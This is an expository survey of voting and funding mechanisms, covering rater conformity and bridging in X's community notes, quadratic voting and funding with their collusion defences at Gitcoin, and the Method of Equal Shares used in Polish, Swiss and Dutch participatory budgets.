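Scoring raters against the final result can change how honest people vote. In September 2022, the platform began scoring contributors by whether their ratings matched each note's final status. New contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes, so anyone who expected to be outvoted had a reason to rate a note to match its expected status instead of giving their own opinion.

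Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater's reported opinion as

ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and falls as a note becomes more controversial. Suppose a rater privately gives a note 1 but expects the result to be 0.2. If ρ is 0.5, they report 0.6. The researchers prove that with enough data the core model recovers each note's quality if everyone is honest, but that conformity biases its estimates.

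They then compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the majority side of the viewpoint line rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the remaining minority moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with other raters.

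These changes fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company later that month. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had started to judge notes more on their merits, which is what the system is meant to encourage, though this would not explain the move away from controversial notes as easily.

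As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who behave consistently, after allowing for their leniency and viewpoint. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority would keep their influence if they did so predictably. On data from 2023 and 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. It removes the direct reward for conformity, but consistent raters are not necessarily honest. An account that always supports its own camp is very predictable and could gain influence.

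### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed a different publication rule in November 2026. It keeps the estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoints but replaces the quality threshold with a comparison to past decisions. For each side of the viewpoint line, the rule records four things about a note:

- the total strength of its support;
- the total strength of its opposition;
- the number of ratings;
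- the number of ratings from people far from the centre.

One note dominates another if each side gives it at least as much support and no more opposition, and it has at least as many ratings of both kinds. Suppose an earlier note had a support strength of 3 from the left and 2 from the right. A new note with 4 and 2 can dominate it if it also meets the other conditions, but a note with 10 and 1 cannot, because it has less support from the right.

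The rule publishes a note if the note dominates at least five notes that X has already published, no previously rejected note dominates it, and its total support exceeds a minimum. These conditions must still hold after adding one opposing rating of maximum strength to either side. If the raters' estimates and the list of precedents stay fixed, another favourable rating can never cause a note to lose approval. X's core algorithm does not guarantee this, because a weakly favourable rating can lower a note's average.

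Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670. These included about three-quarters of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. When both systems published a note, the new rule was usually faster, with a median lead of 0.9 hours.

Laprevotte compared the notes' quality using ratings from contributors whom X had sampled at random. They rated the new rule's additions helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X had published and 92.0% for notes that both systems published. The new rule therefore seems to find many notes of similar quality to X's less certain choices, though these ratings measure whether contributors find notes helpful rather than whether the notes are true.

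Using the rule alongside X's existing system would make notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. In Laprevotte's tests, the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, while the share that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. The rule also carries over the standards of past decisions, so if X has wrongly demanded too much support for some kinds of notes, there will be few useful precedents for them.

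### Does agreement track truth or fairness?

Agreement between opposing camps is good evidence of accuracy if the camps tend to make different mistakes. A bridging rule can publish a false claim that both camps believe, and it will probably withhold a true claim that one camp rejects. For example, the note in the earlier table that 90 left-wing raters supported and ten right-wing raters opposed could be entirely correct.

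Published notes appear to be usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The larger problem is the content that gets no published note. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of 13 countries, which found that the system flagged too little polarising content around recent elections. *Two Fault Lines* also cites experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. A false post without a note may therefore be more convincing when other posts have notes.

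#### A second line of disagreement

Agreement on one political axis can also hide disagreement on another. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's core model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first again corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, but a third made little difference.

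Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. A note citing a health agency, for example, might appeal to people on the left and right who trust the agency, but not to people on either side who distrust it. With one axis, the model can represent the note's support only as mediocre, even though one group strongly approves.

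Adding a second axis would not automatically get such notes published, because their quality scores are low in both versions of the model. A rule that required agreement on both axes would still reject them. The platform would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough when people disagree about which sources to trust. Selvam and colleagues also warn that extra axes may capture differences in humour or writing style, and a system should not require agreement across those.

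#### Whom bridging protects

Bridging gives the two camps similar power even if one is much larger. This protects a political minority from notes that reflect only the majority's opinions, but it can let a small camp block accurate corrections to its own posts.

The algorithm gives less protection to groups that the political axis does not separate from everyone else. Suppose a religious minority has members on both the left and the right, and most people outside it believe the same false claim about its members. A note repeating the claim could win support from both political camps, which the algorithm would treat as successful bridging, and the minority's objections might be too few to stop it.

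Small language communities face a different problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of the notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, and of the languages they compared, only Hindi remained below the worldwide rate. The smallest communities thus have too few published notes mainly because they have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more people who can rate notes in those languages.

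## Quadratic voting and funding and their defences against collusion

Bridging protects a minority by requiring support from both camps, but it largely ignores how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes at a rising price, so a few who care a great deal can outvote many who care a little. Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations, with a sponsor adding the most money to projects with many donors. Both rules work well in theory if everyone acts alone, but they reward people who coordinate or open false accounts. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has tried to fix this with connection-oriented quadratic funding, which reduces the subsidy when a project's donors all belong to the same group, though this defence depends on who defines the groups.

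### Why the price is quadratic

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) object that one-person-one-vote does not give proportional weight to people with stronger interests. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes for or against a proposal costs v², in money or credits. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Suppose a voter would gain u if the proposal passed, and each vote they buy raises its chance of passing by p. Their expected gain is p × u × v − v², which is highest when

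v = p × u / 2.

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care (u), and the side with the greater total value wins. Other pricing rules distort this. If v votes cost v³, the number of votes a person buys grows only with the square root of u, so strong preferences count for too little. If each vote costs the same, people buy either none or as many as they can afford.

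In the earlier airport example, suppose 51 people would each gain $10,000 from the airport, 49 would each lose $100,000, and p is 0.02%. Each supporter then buys one vote for $1 and each opponent buys ten for $100, so the airport loses by 490 votes to 51.

This argument assumes that people act alone, agree on p and value a dollar equally. In practice, p depends on the election. If one side is far ahead, a single vote hardly matters, so most people buy very few. One determined person could then buy the result cheaply. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that the risk of such extremists makes other people buy more votes, and that successful attempts to buy the result become very rare as the population grows.

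To keep wealth out of the vote, a designer can give everyone the same number of credits to spread over several decisions. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. But someone who cares deeply about every issue has no more influence than someone who cares mildly about every issue. Equal credits can also bring back vote-splitting. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, prove that quadratic voting is independent of clones if adding a clone does not change anyone's votes for the other options. That condition fails when a voter who has spent all 100 credits on A wants to support its clone equally, because their votes for A must drop from ten to about seven.

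### Sharing the cost of votes

Under quadratic voting, unlike in an ordinary majority vote, people who already agree can gain by coordinating their ballots. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* presents this as its main concern about the system. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits.

Members of a group also buy more votes when they pursue their joint interest. If the 51 airport supporters agree to count one another's gains as their own, each vote is worth 51 times as much to them, so each buys 51 votes for $2,601. The airport then wins by 2,601 votes to 490, although it costs its opponents $4.9 million and benefits its supporters by only $510,000.

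Every member has a reason to break this agreement. Someone who secretly buys one vote instead of 51 saves $2,600 and lowers the airport's chances by one percentage point, which costs them $100. *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that this incentive protects against collusion only if the ballot is so secret that voters cannot prove how they voted. Otherwise a rich person could pay thousands of people to cast one vote each and avoid the rising price of additional votes.

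Georgescu and colleagues show that groups can also collude without any member spending more credits. Suppose one voter casts five votes on a first issue and one on a second, while another does the reverse. Each spends 26 credits. If both cast three votes on each issue, the totals stay the same and each spends only 18, leaving credits for more votes. Opponents can make deals too. Five people who cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes can switch to 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, which reduces the credits they use from 157 to 5 without changing the total. Almost any group whose members have different priorities can make such deals, though members may still be tempted to return to their original votes.

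### How large a conspiracy would have to be

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how many conspirators it would take to do serious harm in a large election. He based his numbers on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage and assumed the worst case, in which the conspirators are the people with the strongest feelings on one side. The answer depends on what everyone else expects:

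- If nobody suspects a conspiracy and its members keep their word, three to seven people could be enough.
- If one side is the favourite and no member may have a reason to defect, the group needs nearly 100 people.
- If the public knows that such a group probably exists, it needs about 1,000, because other people expect a closer result and buy more votes.

Similarly, one person using one or two dozen false accounts could do damage if nobody expected the fraud, but would need hundreds of thousands of accounts if other participants expected it.

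Weyl concludes that the authorities would probably detect a conspiracy large enough to matter. That is less reassuring for an online vote among anonymous accounts. His estimates assume that a few people have extremely strong preferences. If there is an upper limit on how much anyone cares, two unsuspected conspirators could be enough to matter. Weyl used approximations instead of full proofs and put his confidence at 90% or more for some results and about 75% for others.

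He also considered voters who misjudge their chance of changing the result. He measured inefficiency on a scale from 0, for a rule that always picks the option with the greater total value, to 1, for a rule that never does. In a large, evenly balanced election it approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of people's misjudgments divided by their average. If preferences follow a bell curve, majority rule has an inefficiency of about 0.10. Quadratic voting does that badly only if σ reaches about 0.76. When one side is ahead, overestimating one's influence actually helps, because ordinary voters buy more votes and extremists must pay more to outbid them. These results assume that the misjudgments are unrelated to what people want.

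That assumption can fail because supporters of the expected loser tend to think the race is closer than the favourite's supporters do, so they buy more votes for the same strength of feeling. In Weyl's examples, this never raised inefficiency above 5%. In the example based on the California referendum, quadratic voting had an inefficiency of 4% and majority rule 47%, but majority rule did better in examples with symmetric preferences. Weyl also cites a laboratory experiment and a field experiment that supported quadratic voting, though controlled trials are weak evidence about large elections in which people have more to gain by cheating.

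### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, extended the idea to projects that anyone can propose, such as free software or local news. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (Σ √cᵢ)²,

and a sponsor pays the difference between F and the donations.

| Donations | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |
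| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One person gives $1 from each of 100 false accounts | $10,000 | $9,900 |

If the person with false accounts owns the project, they get their $100 back and keep $9,900 of the sponsor's money.

The subsidy is meant to solve the free-rider problem. When a project benefits many people, each donor has a reason to stop giving once another dollar brings that donor less than a dollar of benefit, even if it would still bring others a great deal. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from person i raises the project's funding by Σ√c / √cᵢ dollars. In the second row of the table, an extra cent from one donor adds about a dollar. If Vᵢ′ is the benefit that person i gets from the project's last dollar, they keep giving until

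Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ / Σ√c.

Summing this over all donors gives ΣVᵢ′ = 1. Funding is therefore at its best level, where the last dollar creates exactly one dollar of total benefit.

The proof assumes that donors act alone and for their own benefit, that each further dollar helps less than the one before, and that donors ignore the cost of the subsidy. It also assumes unlimited money for the subsidy, while real sponsors have to scale it down. Scaling it down does not stop fraud. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, shows that if the sponsor pays a fraction k of the full subsidy, two people who each put M dollars into a fake project can collect 2kM from the sponsor. They can collect more by increasing M, until the money runs out.

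Real people are harder to coordinate than false accounts. Buterin and colleagues imagine a cartel of 100 members who each give $1,000 to a project that they own together. If the project receives a tenth of the amount the formula prescribes, it gets $1 million, or $10,000 per member. A member who gives nothing while the others contribute still gets $9,801, and so ends up $801 better off than if they had contributed. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that a large group can still profit when some members defect. If half the cartel gives nothing, the project gets $250,000, so each member who paid $1,000 still receives $2,500. False accounts never defect, which is why Buterin and colleagues consider identity checks essential. They also recommend auditing small groups that receive large subsidies.

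### Donors who already cooperate

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding gives a project too much money if donors care about one another, even if nobody cheats. A person who benefits from a project gives to it, and friends who want that person to benefit give too, so the formula counts the same benefit more than once.

When projects compete for a fixed pool, this takes money from other projects. In one of their examples, the first project benefits two people and the second benefits only one, but that person has many friends who donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share of the pool approaches 100%.

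The proof depends on a moral choice to leave out the satisfaction people get from helping their friends. If that satisfaction counted as a benefit, the same calculation would show that the project received the right amount. Miller, Weyl and Kanich exclude it to avoid counting benefits twice, which is common in economics but not the only defensible choice.

### Collusion resistance and three earlier repairs

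Under an initial definition, a rule is collusion-resistant if the subsidy grows no faster than √x both when one person gives x dollars and when every member of a group gives x dollars. Ordinary quadratic funding meets only the first condition. If one person gives four times as much, the subsidy at most doubles, but if everyone in a group does, the subsidy the group generates quadruples. A stricter definition also requires diminishing returns when a group adds members.

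Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found problems with three earlier repairs.

**Pairwise discounting** reduces the subsidy for any two donors who often support the same projects. If they give a and b to a project, their subsidy is 2M√(ab) / (M + s), where s is the sum of √(ab) over every project they both support and M is a limit set by the designer. No pair can extract more than 2M, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. If M is $1, the 100 false accounts in the table still collect $4,950. The rule also penalises people who agree independently. For example, a reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies* notes that the donations of people who always support action on climate change would count for less and less.

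**Cluster match** adds up each group's donations before taking the square root, so a group counts as one donor. If someone belongs to several groups, the method divides their donation among those groups, so that person counts as several donors. If a person in ten groups gives $100 to a project with no other donors, the project would receive (10 × √10)² = $1,000.

**Offset match** gives less weight to donors with more connections. If two colleagues share all their goals, it divides the square root of each one's donation by √2. This works if both give the same amount, but if one gives $100 and the other gives nothing, the project receives only $50. In some cases a donation adds nothing, so the donor would do better to give elsewhere.

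### The connection-oriented formula

Connection-oriented quadratic funding subsidises agreement between groups instead of between individuals. For two groups g and h, let D(g, h) be the total donations to a project from people who are in g but not in h. If someone belongs to several groups, only a share of their donation counts in each, and the shares add up to one. The project's subsidy is

Σ √(D(g, h) × D(h, g)),

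where the sum counts each pair of groups once in each order. If everyone is in a group of their own, this gives the same subsidy as ordinary quadratic funding.

Suppose there are two separate communities and three projects, each with 16 donors who give $1 apiece. The last two columns show how each rule would divide a fixed pool.

| Donors from each community | Ordinary subsidy | Connection-oriented subsidy | Ordinary share | Connection-oriented share |
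|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 240 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 15 and 1 | 240 | 7.7 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 and 8 | 240 | 16 | 33% | 67% |

The new rule favours the project with support from both communities. But it gives so much weight to a single outsider that 15 colluding donors could raise their share of the pool from zero to a third by placing one false account in the other community.

This version does not guarantee resistance to collusion. An earlier version did, by taking an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had a connection to the other group, so that $100 counted as $10. But at Gitcoin the groups overlapped so much that often every donation got the extra square root, and the projects ended up with very similar amounts. Staff, organisers and grant recipients worried that good projects no longer stood out, and the designers gave up the guarantee.

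### The evidence from Gitcoin

Gitcoin funds free software and other public goods with money from foundations and companies. It runs funding rounds, each with a list of approved projects and a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. Until late 2023 it used earlier forms of quadratic funding, for at least part of that time with pairwise discounting. Since then, according to Miller, Weyl and Kanich, it has run 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. About $4 million of this went through 32 rounds that used either the connection-oriented rule or a mixture of it and the ordinary rule. The ordinary rule could have up to three-quarters of the weight in a mixture, so these figures overstate how much money the connection-oriented rule directed.

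The researchers also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six said that ordinary quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and several described it as a popularity contest. *The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025) similarly criticises "beauty contests". One manager explained that donors lacked time to read every description, so they chose projects whose names they remembered. All eight thought that the new rule distributed money better, but half worried that it would discourage participation, because advertising was less effective and a donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy. One observed that the rule penalised experienced donors who had independently reached the same conclusions.

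These interviews show that managers liked the rule, but they do not show that better projects won. The researchers did not interview donors or grant recipients. They had also designed the rule themselves, and one of them was working part-time for Gitcoin when they did.

Their simulations measured welfare directly. They divided 25 donors into five groups and calculated how much each donor would give to a single project under each rule. The connection-oriented rule came closer to the best possible total welfare than ordinary quadratic funding or unsubsidised donations, whether donors cared only about their own group or equally about everyone. But the simulations had no attackers, competing projects or limit on the subsidy, so they did not test the problems that matter most at Gitcoin.

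### Who defines the groups

A company could group people by department, and a city could group them by neighbourhood. The choice of groups affects which projects get money. In the table above, the project with 16 donors from one community gets no subsidy. If an official divided that community into two neighbourhoods with eight donors each, the project's subsidy would rise to 16, the same as for the project with support from both communities. If people declared their own groups, they would have a reason to hide the connections that reduce their subsidy.

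Gitcoin knew little about its donors and tried three methods of grouping them. It first looked at public blockchain records of event attendance and membership in organisations, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then grouped people who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could easily defeat this by having each account also make tiny donations to a different set of other projects. Seven other projects would give enough combinations to make 128 accounts look unrelated.

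The method it adopted treats each project as a group, and donors belong to the group of every project they support, in proportion to how much they give it. Colluding accounts therefore have to spend more to disguise themselves. Suppose two accounts each give $10 to a target project and some money to a second project, different for each account. The subsidy before scaling is only about 0.2 if the second donations are 10 cents each, compared with 10 if they are $10 each. Attackers who secretly control several approved projects could still send those second donations to themselves.

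Under the formula, a donor who supports only one project adds nothing to its subsidy, because everyone who gives to that project belongs to its group. This prevents a crowd of single-purpose accounts from increasing the subsidy, but it also excludes the donation of an honest person who can afford only one, or who came to Gitcoin to support a friend's work.

### Unequal wealth

The amount people give shows how much they care only if they can equally afford to give. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already achieved a fair distribution of resources by other means. Without that fair distribution, quadratic funding helps many small donors against one large donor, but not a poor group against an equally large rich one. If 100 people give $1 each to one project and 100 richer people give $100 each to another, the second project gets 99% of the subsidy. The connection-oriented formula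 does not change this when both projects' donors come from the same mix of groups.

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes this advantage in quadratic voting, and a sponsor could do the same in quadratic funding by giving each person an equal sum to donate. But free credits make false accounts more valuable. Someone who divides 100 credits among 100 accounts can cast 100 votes instead of ten. If each account comes with its own 100 credits, they can cast 1,000.

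## The Method of Equal Shares in public budgets

Giving everyone equal credits keeps wealth out of quadratic voting. The Method of Equal Shares similarly gives each voter an equal imaginary share of a public budget. It funds a project only if the project's supporters can pay for it from their shares. A group with 40% of the voters can therefore direct about 40% of the budget, as long as its members agree on what to fund. Several Polish, Swiss and Dutch cities have used the method since 2023. Its main weaknesses are that it leaves money unspent and rewards people who hide their support for a popular project.

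These cities use the method for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). Paris, Madrid, Seoul, New York and three other large cities together allocated about €75 million through participatory budgeting in 2023.

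### Why funding the most popular projects can exclude people

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose 100 residents share a budget of €100,000. Sixty of them approve four projects that cost €25,000 each, and the other forty approve two projects that cost €20,000 each. The city spends the whole budget on the first group's four projects, so none of the second group's projects are funded.

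Some cities divide the budget among districts and hold a separate vote in each. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), who adapted the Method of Equal Shares to budgets in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, point out several problems with this. A project on a boundary must belong to one district, so people on the other side cannot vote for it. Parents or cyclists who live all over the city cannot combine their votes. Peters and his coauthors wanted a citywide rule that protects any group with shared preferences. Unlike robust lotteries and connection-oriented quadratic funding, it would not require an official to list the groups first.

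### Justified representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) defined this kind of protection for committees in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. If a group is large enough to deserve a seat and all its members approve the same candidate, the committee must include a candidate approved by at least one member. Under an extended version, larger groups that agree on more candidates are entitled to more seats. Peters and colleagues adapted this version to projects with different costs. If a group's share of the budget could pay for a set of projects that all its members approve, at least one member must get as many approved projects as the set contains.

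Formally, n voters share a budget b, A(i) is the set of projects that voter i approves, and W is the set of funded projects. Extended justified representation covers every group S and every set of projects T for which

- every member of S approves every project in T, and
- cost(T) ≤ b × |S|/n.

In each such case, some member i of S must have |A(i) ∩ W| ≥ |T|.

In the example, the forty people's share is €40,000, exactly the cost of their two projects, so the city must fund both. The other group's €60,000 covers two of its four projects, so the city must fund at least two of them. Funding a third would raise the total to €115,000, which exceeds the budget. Only funding two projects for each group meets the condition.

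The condition requires this for only one member because no rule can guarantee the full number to every member of every such group. But it also applies to smaller groups within the group, so if the group is still large enough without its satisfied member, one of the others must be satisfied too.

### How the method works

The Method of Equal Shares repeats a simple calculation:

1. Give each voter an equal share of the budget.
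2. For each unfunded project, find the lowest price ρ at which its supporters can cover the cost, if each pays ρ or, if they have less than that, everything they have left. This is the ρ for which Σ min(bᵢ, ρ) equals the project's cost, where bᵢ is what supporter i has left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest ρ and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group of supporters can afford another project.

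| Project funded | Each supporter pays | Each of the sixty has left | Each of the forty has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| The sixty's first | €416.67 | €583.33 | €1,000 |
| The sixty's second | €416.67 | €166.67 | €1,000 |
| The forty's first | €500 | €166.67 | €500 |
| The forty's second | €500 | €166.67 | €0 |

The sixty have €10,000 left between them, which is not enough for a third project, so the method stops with €90,000 spent.

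Supporters pay different amounts when some cannot afford an equal share of the cost. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives the example of a €50 project with five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33 each. If voters give points instead of approvals, each supporter's payment is proportional to the points they gave, up to what they have left.

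The method satisfies extended justified representation because it always buys at the lowest price. Suppose a group's share of the budget could pay for a set T of projects that all its members approve. While every member can still pay, each unfunded project in T would cost each member at most the project's cost divided by the size of the group. The first member to run short has paid no more per project than they would have paid for T. Their equal share would have covered their part of T, so they must already have at least as many projects as T contains.

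An older rule, Proportional Approval Voting, gives a voter's first funded project a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and chooses the affordable set with the highest total across voters. It satisfies extended justified representation when all projects cost the same, but not always when costs differ. In the example, two projects for each group score 60 × 1.5 + 40 × 1.5 = 150. Three projects for the sixty and one for the forty also score 60 × 11/6 + 40 × 1 = 150, so the forty could lose their second project in a tie-break. Peters and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only people's preferences and which sets of projects are affordable, without using each project's cost, must sometimes violate extended justified representation.

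#### Groups that only partly agree

Extended justified representation protects a group only if its members approve the same projects. A stronger condition, fully justified representation, also covers a group whose members each approve at least ℓ projects in an affordable set, even if no project has everyone's approval. At least one member must then get ℓ approved projects. The Method of Equal Shares sometimes fails this condition. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) presents a different, computationally efficient method that always comes within one project of satisfying it. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, extends related conditions from approvals to numerical ratings. These conditions are quick to check by computer and do not require members of a group to agree.

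The most demanding condition, called the core, requires that no group could use its share of the money to buy projects that every member prefers to the funded ones. Peters and colleagues show that this can be impossible when people value projects to different degrees. In their example, six voters can afford three of six equally expensive projects. The voters form two trios, each with cyclic preferences over its own three projects. Because only three can be funded, one trio gets at most one of its projects. Two of its members, a third of all voters, then both prefer another project that a third of the budget could buy.

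### Unspent money

The basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average in real participatory budgeting votes, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore add a completion step, which can allocate more of the budget than the method itself.

The simplest completion funds the most popular remaining projects that still fit. Another, called Add1, raises everyone's imaginary share one unit at a time and reruns the method, stopping just before the total exceeds the real budget. Neither can spend the €10,000 left in the example, because every remaining project costs €25,000. Under Add1, the sixty cannot afford a third project until shares reach €1,250, which would bring the total to €115,000 and put it over budget.

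The two completions give different results if one of the forty forgets to approve the group's second project. After paying for the first project, the other 39 have €500 each, or €19,500 in total, which is €500 short of the second project's cost. The method then leaves €30,000 unspent. Completion by popularity spends €25,000 of this on a third project for the sixty. Add1 raises each share to €1,013, which lets the 39 pay for their second project and restores the original result.

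Both results satisfy extended justified representation, because 39 people are entitled to only €39,000 and the two projects cost €40,000. In general, neither completion can break this guarantee when voters approve projects, because funding more projects never reduces what a group has, and a result that is fair for a larger imaginary budget is also fair for the real one. But cities lose the simpler guarantee that supporters pay for every project from equal shares of the real budget. After completion by popularity, for example, the sixty have received projects worth €75,000. *Strengthening Proportionality* offers a completion that keeps this simpler guarantee, and its main guarantee still holds whichever affordable projects a city adds.

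Other designs change the method itself. Bounded overspending lets the supporters of a popular project exceed their shares by a limited amount. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) studies rules that select some projects first and spend the rest of the money by equal shares. The designer must then decide whether to deduct the cost of the first projects from their supporters' shares or divide the remaining money equally among everyone.

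### Results in Polish and Swiss cities

The Polish municipality of Wieliczka was the first to use the Method of Equal Shares, in 2023, according to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*. Flanigan and Volić report that 18% of voters got none of the projects they had approved, compared with the 28% who would have got none if the municipality had funded the projects with the most votes. The south of the municipality also got projects, which it would not have under the old rule.

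Aarau, in Switzerland, used the method two months later to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The method funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded seven. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that the third and sixth most popular projects, both expensive, lost to 12 cheaper ones. The result satisfied the preferences of 75% of voters instead of 50%. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, every district got a project, whereas the usual rule would have chosen only citywide projects and projects in the centre.

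Another Polish municipality, Świecie, funded 17 of 22 projects in September 2023. *Świecie 2023* explains that the municipality required voters to choose at least three projects, partly because half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one, and their shares of the budget often went unused if that project was not funded. Świecie also excluded any project whose share of the vote was less than a third of its share of the budget. This ruled out one project that would have taken 48.2% of the money with support from 14.7% of voters.

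These comparisons apply the old rule to ballots cast under the new one, but voters and project proposers might have behaved differently under the old rule. Aarau told proposers that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. Pournaras found that the average proposal there cost 48.4% less, as a share of the budget, than is typical under the usual rule. But this was Aarau's first participatory budget, so there is no earlier vote there to compare it with.

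Funding more projects also does not necessarily produce more benefit. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that equal shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects. Pournaras reports that welfare, education and culture gain, while infrastructure and sustainable development lose because they cost more. A proportional result can lower total utility, as in the earlier example of a city that could afford five of ten projects.

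Adoption has continued on a small scale. Pournaras lists later votes in Assen, the Netherlands, and Winterthur, Switzerland. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends the method to let people take part as groups as well as individually. Researchers have also applied justified representation to sets of written statements.

### Whether voters find the results fair

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 fictional projects, then showed them one set of winners chosen by popularity and one chosen by equal shares, without naming the methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the fairness of the first set 2.99 and the second 3.61. After an explanation, the ratings moved further apart, to 2.97 and 3.93. Students tended to rate the popularity result as fairer when it included more of their own choices,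 but there was no significant link of this kind for the equal-shares result.

Among students who read how both rules worked, only 49% said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for funding by popularity. Yet this group rated equal shares as much fairer after reading the explanation. Charts of how each result divided money among districts also raised the fairness rating of equal shares, and lowered that of the popularity result. Aarau used both kinds of explanation. A city can show people that a result is balanced even if many of them could not calculate it, but they then have to trust someone else's calculation.

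The students had no stake in the fictional budget they judged, and one of the method's inventors helped run the experiment. The evidence from Aarau comes from a real vote. Pournaras reports that 26% more people preferred the new voting methods after the vote than before it, and 44% more found them fairer. However, 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 answered the one afterwards, and people who liked the process may have been more likely to answer the second.

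### Hiding support for a popular project

Only a project's supporters pay for it, but everyone can use it, so people can gain by leaving a likely winner off their ballots. Suppose 100 residents share €100,000 equally and all want a €40,000 park. Ninety also want a €54,000 library, and the other ten want a €10,000 bicycle shelter. If everyone votes honestly, each person pays €400 for the park. The ninety then spend their remaining €600 each on the library, and the ten cannot afford the shelter.

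If the ten hide their support for the park, the ninety must pay €444 each for it. The ninety then cannot afford the library, but the ten have enough for the shelter. Add1 cannot get the library funded either, because all three projects together cost €104,000, which exceeds the budget. The ten get both the park and the shelter, the ninety lose the library, and half the budget is unspent.

Flanigan and Volić warn that proportional rules may encourage people to approve only their highest priorities. Requiring three choices does not prevent this, because voters can add projects that have no chance of winning and pay nothing for them. The main deterrent is the risk of losing the park. The ten must be confident that enough other people will pay for it, because nobody gets it if too many residents try the same trick.

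### Splitting projects and changing the ballot

Proposers can also gain by splitting projects. In the original example, the sixty can afford only two of their four projects. If one proposer divides a €25,000 project into five equal parts and the sixty approve them all, each part costs a supporter only €83. The method funds all five parts first, and the sixty can then afford only one of the other three projects. Points can correct this if voters divide the points they would have given the whole project among its parts.

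Splitting a project can also be useful, because the sixty could then spend their last €10,000 on the first stage of a third project. Pournaras recommends this for projects such as networks of bicycle lanes, which a city can extend over several years, but it would not work for a bridge. Yang and colleagues note that funding by popularity instead encourages people to inflate costs and combine projects, because it is not very sensitive to costs.

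Yang and colleagues also compared the winners under six ballot formats, including approvals, rankings and points. On average, changing the format altered the funding of 1.13 projects under equal shares and 1.69 under the popularity rule. The format still matters, as Wieliczka's single-choice ballots showed. The students preferred ranking five projects or distributing ten points among five, and their least favorite format was approving as many projects as they wanted.

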